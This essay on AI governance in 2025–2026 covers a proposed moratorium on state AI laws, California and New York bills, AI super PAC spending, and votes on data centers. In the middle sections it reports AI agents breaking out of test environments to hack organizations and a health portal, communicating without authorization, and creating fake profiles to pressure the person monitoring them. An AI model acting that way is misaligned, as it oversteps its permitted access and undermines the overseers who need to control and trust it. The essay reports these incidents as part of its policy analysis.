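The hastiest proposal of the period would have blocked AI regulation. On May 11, 2025, House Republicans published a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a huge budget bill. The House passed the bill eleven days later by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

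Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. The concern that so many sets of rules would slow companies is reasonable, and SB 1047's opponents had raised it too. But Congress had no federal safety law to replace the state laws, so preemption would have left almost no rules specific to frontier AI for ten years. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did many Republican governors. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

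President Trump returned to the idea that December, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, and Illinois still passed SB 315 the following year.

### Comparing the records

| Measure | Time in the legislature | Main changes | Who took part | Ways to revise it |
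|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Seven months | Ten amended versions | Safety groups, a few unions, trade associations, AI companies, open-source developers | Yearly agency rules on computing thresholds |
| SB 53 | Eight months | Safety rules added in July, then cut back by September | Much the same groups, after public comments on the expert report | New statute, after yearly recommendations |
| RAISE Act | Three months, then six more before the governor signed | Smaller fines and no ban on release | Safety groups, AI companies, the governor's office | New statute |
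| EU AI Act | Three years | Rules for general-purpose models added | Governments, parties, companies and campaigners, with closed final talks | Commission can change the computing threshold |
| Digital Omnibus | Eight months | High-risk duties delayed | Governments, parties, companies and campaigners | New EU law |
| Federal moratorium | Eleven days in the House | Senate removed it | Few outside Congress before the House vote | New statute, or expiry after ten years |

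Legislators do not seem to have rushed SB 1047 through out of fear. Seven months is not long for a subject this technical, and the Senate's early votes were careless, but critics had time to find the worst mistakes and legislators fixed several of them. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler (2024) credits the bill with starting a discussion about innovation, safety and the role of states. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed it. Weiss-Blatt's claim about regret also fails here, because Newsom had never supported the bill and the legislators who passed it soon wrote another.

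The argument was long partly because the AI industry was able to fight the legislation. SB 1047 threatened rich companies in the state where many of them are based. After September 11, the people likely to suffer from the PATRIOT Act had no comparable lobby. Fear may still produce hasty law when its targets have little political power, and we can't rule that out from the AI laws of these years.

They are also weak evidence that alarm gave ordinary people more influence. Most of the people who changed SB 1047's wording represented a company, a trade association or a campaign group. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) cited public support after the veto, but the group had co-sponsored the bill. None of these legislatures asked a citizens' forum to review a draft early enough to change the text.

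## Who gained authority in the alarm of autumn 2026

The alarm of 2023 was about what AI might do, but by September 2026 AI agents had broken into other people's computer systems, and the public had learned of it mainly from the companies responsible. California's SB 53, then in force, arguably did not require a company to report a break-in that injured nobody.

### Break-ins and unanswered letters

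OpenAI made the first disclosure on July 21, after two of its models reportedly escaped a closed test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and announced on July 30 that three of its models had hacked three organizations during security tests. According to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, left them connected. The earliest break-in happened in April. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and had created fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

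Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 House colleagues wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on August 10. They wanted the logs, answers to 17 questions within two weeks, congressional hearings and federal rules. They called the incidents "deeply troubling," but they also asked good questions. Anthropic had blamed operational failures rather than the models' aims, because the models' written reasoning suggested they believed the internet was simulated. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behavior, and they asked what other evidence the company had.

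Casar (2026) complained on September 2 that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. For example, it had not said how often in the past year its internally used models had acted outside their permitted environment. Anthropic did promise to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on a review. It also said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the break-ins, but Casar noted that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs.

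Anthropic could decline because a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but all 22 signatories were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the committees. The company therefore decided how much elected representatives could see.

OpenAI disclosed more, publishing a full technical report on August 26. It also isolated the model involved and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. In the report, OpenAI admitted that an internal team had noticed the models' unauthorized communication in late May, but that no one had grasped how serious it was. Holding back the training run was a small version of the pause that the 2023 open letter had demanded, but OpenAI chose it alone and could end it without asking anyone.

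More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July letter, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The request does not specify who would set the pace.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives."

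In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere. But an investigator can do little with a warning about future pressure, so what happened next depended on whether politicians chose to act.

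Several colleagues made the warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell," and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Cruz's reaction was more surprising because he had championed the moratorium on state AI laws the year before. As chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he could also hold hearings, which Casar could not. Sanders and Casar's bill, which included an indefinite pause and prison terms, had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

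Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, ten days after Casar accused the company of withholding information. The essay called for slower progress across the industry. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. The comparison could support the view that AI companies should wait for legislators, or that legislators are too slow to wait for. A slower pace helps legislators only if companies also accept rules they cannot rewrite themselves.

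### The White House and California

President Trump called the fear a hoax on September 14. Three weeks later, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force fits the prediction that alarm moves power to security agencies. Clayton answers to the president, and intelligence officials do much of their work in secret. But the task force did not visibly take over any decision, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models in November. Trump's statements also make it hard to attribute the task force to fear of runaway AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*,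 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported.

The rivalry with China did produce a binding rule. From that same day, the US government required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as an interim final rule, which normally takes effect before officials consider public comments. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely. The rule, which was meant to keep China behind, may therefore slow Moonshot's AI development more than all of that autumn's warnings slowed any company's.

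In California, Governor Newsom directed officials to develop proposals that might include a "kill switch," according to Sacchi and Buzzelli. SB 1047, which he had vetoed, would have required one. The directive binds those officials, but companies would face a new duty only after a further law or regulation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so much of that decision will fall to his successor.

### Britain and Australia

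In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models, but neither could commit the government to these proposals.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." An elected government was unaware of a breach of its own system for about three months, which is a strong case for mandatory reporting, whatever one thinks about extinction. By November, the government was planning new rules.

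### Who paid for the campaign

Americans elected a new Congress on November 3. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI groups had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes Public First as having significant backing from Anthropic.

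Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that none of it went to elections. Even with that condition, a gift that covers a nonprofit's non-election work can free other donors' money for campaigns. People connected with two of the leading AI companies were funding opposite sides of the argument about how to regulate them.

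Some candidates kept their independence. Representative Valerie Foushee was one of the few candidates whom AI-skeptic groups spent more than $1 million to support, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Even if some of that money came from Public First, she signed the August letter to Amodei and demanded Anthropic's logs.

The table shows the most expensive primary and four of the competitive general-election races.

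| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | — | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | — | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts beat an independent, 50.3% to 43.7% |
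| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | — | Flint conceded to a Democrat |

A candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of the AI money. Democrats won the three general-election races they ran in, whether the industry's network had opposed or supported them. Stan notes that most Republicans funded by either network lost in the closest races. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but its own candidate in Florida had just lost to the industry's candidate.

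New York's June primary is harder to interpret because Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future removed a prominent opponent, but the likely new member of Congress holds similar views. Bores's defeat may still have made other legislators wary of opposing the industry, which could matter more to the industry than who holds the seat.

Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Curi (2026) points out in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks' advertisements rarely mentioned AI, so voters who saw them had little chance to give an opinion on it. Other groups did make AI an issue. Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation, ran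 advertisements against candidates of both parties over their positions on AI.

### Ballot questions

Voters expressed their views more directly in the 41 local measures on data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the side favoring restrictions won all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial developments.

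Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright, and Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Several of the Illinois votes were only advisory. Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, reports that nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet told their council not to approve data centers, but the council can still approve them. One Wisconsin community went further than a ban by requiring voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

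These votes gave ordinary people authority over where companies can build, but not over what AI agents may do. They are also poor evidence about the September alarm, because opposition to data centers was strong well before Coxon resigned.

Public concern can also change policy without changing who wins. By August, candidates in both parties were rushing to distance themselves from data centers their own leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a *Washington Post* study of candidates' online posts, which turned from mostly positive in 2024 to significantly negative in 2026, with Republicans' posts more negative than Democrats'. If both candidates in a race promise to restrict data centers, opponents of data centers get what they want whoever wins, and the result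 does not show their influence.

### Votes about AI, prices and the president

Democrats won back the House and the Senate. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

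Prices and the president account for much of the result. According to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), about two-thirds of voters in the same poll said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voted for the Democrat. EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters said they had voted to oppose Trump, while a similar share said he was not a factor. CBS News exit polls (2026) found that people whose finances had worsened over two years favored Democrats.

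Many voters said data centers influenced their vote, but few named AI when they had to choose a single issue. In another exit-poll question, which let voters name any number of major factors, more than half named data centers, though other issues mattered more, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In July, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) reports that 29 percent gave an economic answer. AI was not among the answers listed, the least common of which drew 4 percent.

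That was before September, but the alarm does not seem to have overtaken voters' other concerns since then. In an October poll, about eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

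Most voters who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, but the issue may not have been the reason. Most Republicans also opposed having a data center in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. Many opponents of data centers were therefore either Democrats already or Republicans who cared more about something else.

The parties gave voters a reason to switch. Rouhandeh describes a *Newsweek* scorecard that rates members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers," though anger about prices also helped Brown.

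Even a small effect could have decided a close race. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline," beat her by 4.4 percentage points. If just over 2 percent of voters chose Andrews instead of Graham because of data centers, the issue decided the race. The exit polls cannot confirm or exclude an effect of that size. A researcher could measure it by comparing places where a company had proposed a data center with similar places where none had, and checking whether Republicans lost more ground in the first group.

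Electricity prices make the distinction even less clear. Brookings says that many people connect data centers with higher electricity bills, so a vote against a data center can be about both AI and the cost of living. Neither motive amounts to fear of an agent escaping control. The election results are therefore weak evidence of how many voters wanted the rules for autonomous systems that Coxon's warning seemed to call for.

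### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

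Brockman had spent the year financing a campaign for light regulation. That campaign is compatible with the proposal if the companies write the limits themselves. Whether the proposal would add democratic control depends on who judges whether the safeguards are adequate and who can stop a company that ignores that judgment.

The choice of measure raises the same problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options, and a lower number means better prediction. The record of its models that OpenAI had published a week earlier used the company's own code as the test text. Outsiders do not have that code, so they cannot check the figures. Results on public texts would be easier to verify, but developers could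 train on those texts and distort the results.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The technical debate was useful and public, but the participants worked for the companies that the limits would bind. The government may eventually get involved, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can violate antitrust law.

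### Who acted, and who could object

| Actor | Action | Could outsiders contest it? | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Held back a training run, reported on its break-in, proposed limits | Only through criticism | No |
| Anthropic | Disclosed break-ins, withheld logs, called for slower progress | House members tried but could not compel it | No |
| AI company employees | Signed the July letter; Coxon resigned | Yes, in public argument | No |
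| 22 House Democrats | Demanded logs and answers | Anthropic could decline | No |
| Senators Cruz and Sanders | Gave a warning and sponsored a bill, respectively | Yes, through debate and votes on the bill | Only if the bill passed |
| President Trump | Announced the Super Intelligence Force | Hardly, since it needed no vote | Not on companies |
| US export officials | Required licenses for some chips | Mostly after the rule took effect | Yes |
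| Governor Newsom | Asked officials for proposals | Later, if they became bills or regulations | On officials only |
| Local voters | Restricted data centers | Yes, before the vote and at later elections | Yes, except for advisory votes |

One prediction was that alarm would concentrate decisions in companies and executives. Companies made the most important decisions about agents that autumn, including what to disclose and when to resume training, but they already had this authority before the alarm. The chip rule expanded executive power, but rivalry with China explains it better than fear of AI. OpenAI's proposal could become better evidence for the prediction if a few companies adopt limits and legislators treat the matter as settled.

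The other prediction was that alarm would widen participation. More people took part in decisions about AI in 2026, and local voters made several that bind companies. These voters mostly used powers they already had, since American towns have long been able to restrict what people build. On autonomous systems, the widest participation came from elected representatives who asked questions and did not get full answers. Nobody convened a citizens' forum with a promise to act on its findings, as Cambridge's council had in effect done in 1976.

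Three months is little time to judge either prediction. Cambridge took seven months to pass its ordinance, and legislators spent about as long on SB 1047.

### The law in early December

By early December, the alarm had done little to change the law on autonomous systems. Laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect at the start of 2027, but governors had signed both before Coxon resigned. The new local bans on data centers and the federal chip rule were binding, but the Sanders-Casar bill, California's proposals, Australia's planned rules, the British calls for a treaty or a ban, and OpenAI's limits had no legal force.

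The election may do more to help Congress investigate AI companies than to help it pass laws. When Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, they will be able to subpoena the kind of logs that Anthropic withheld from Casar. Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Committees can issue subpoenas without the president's approval, but a federal safety law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.
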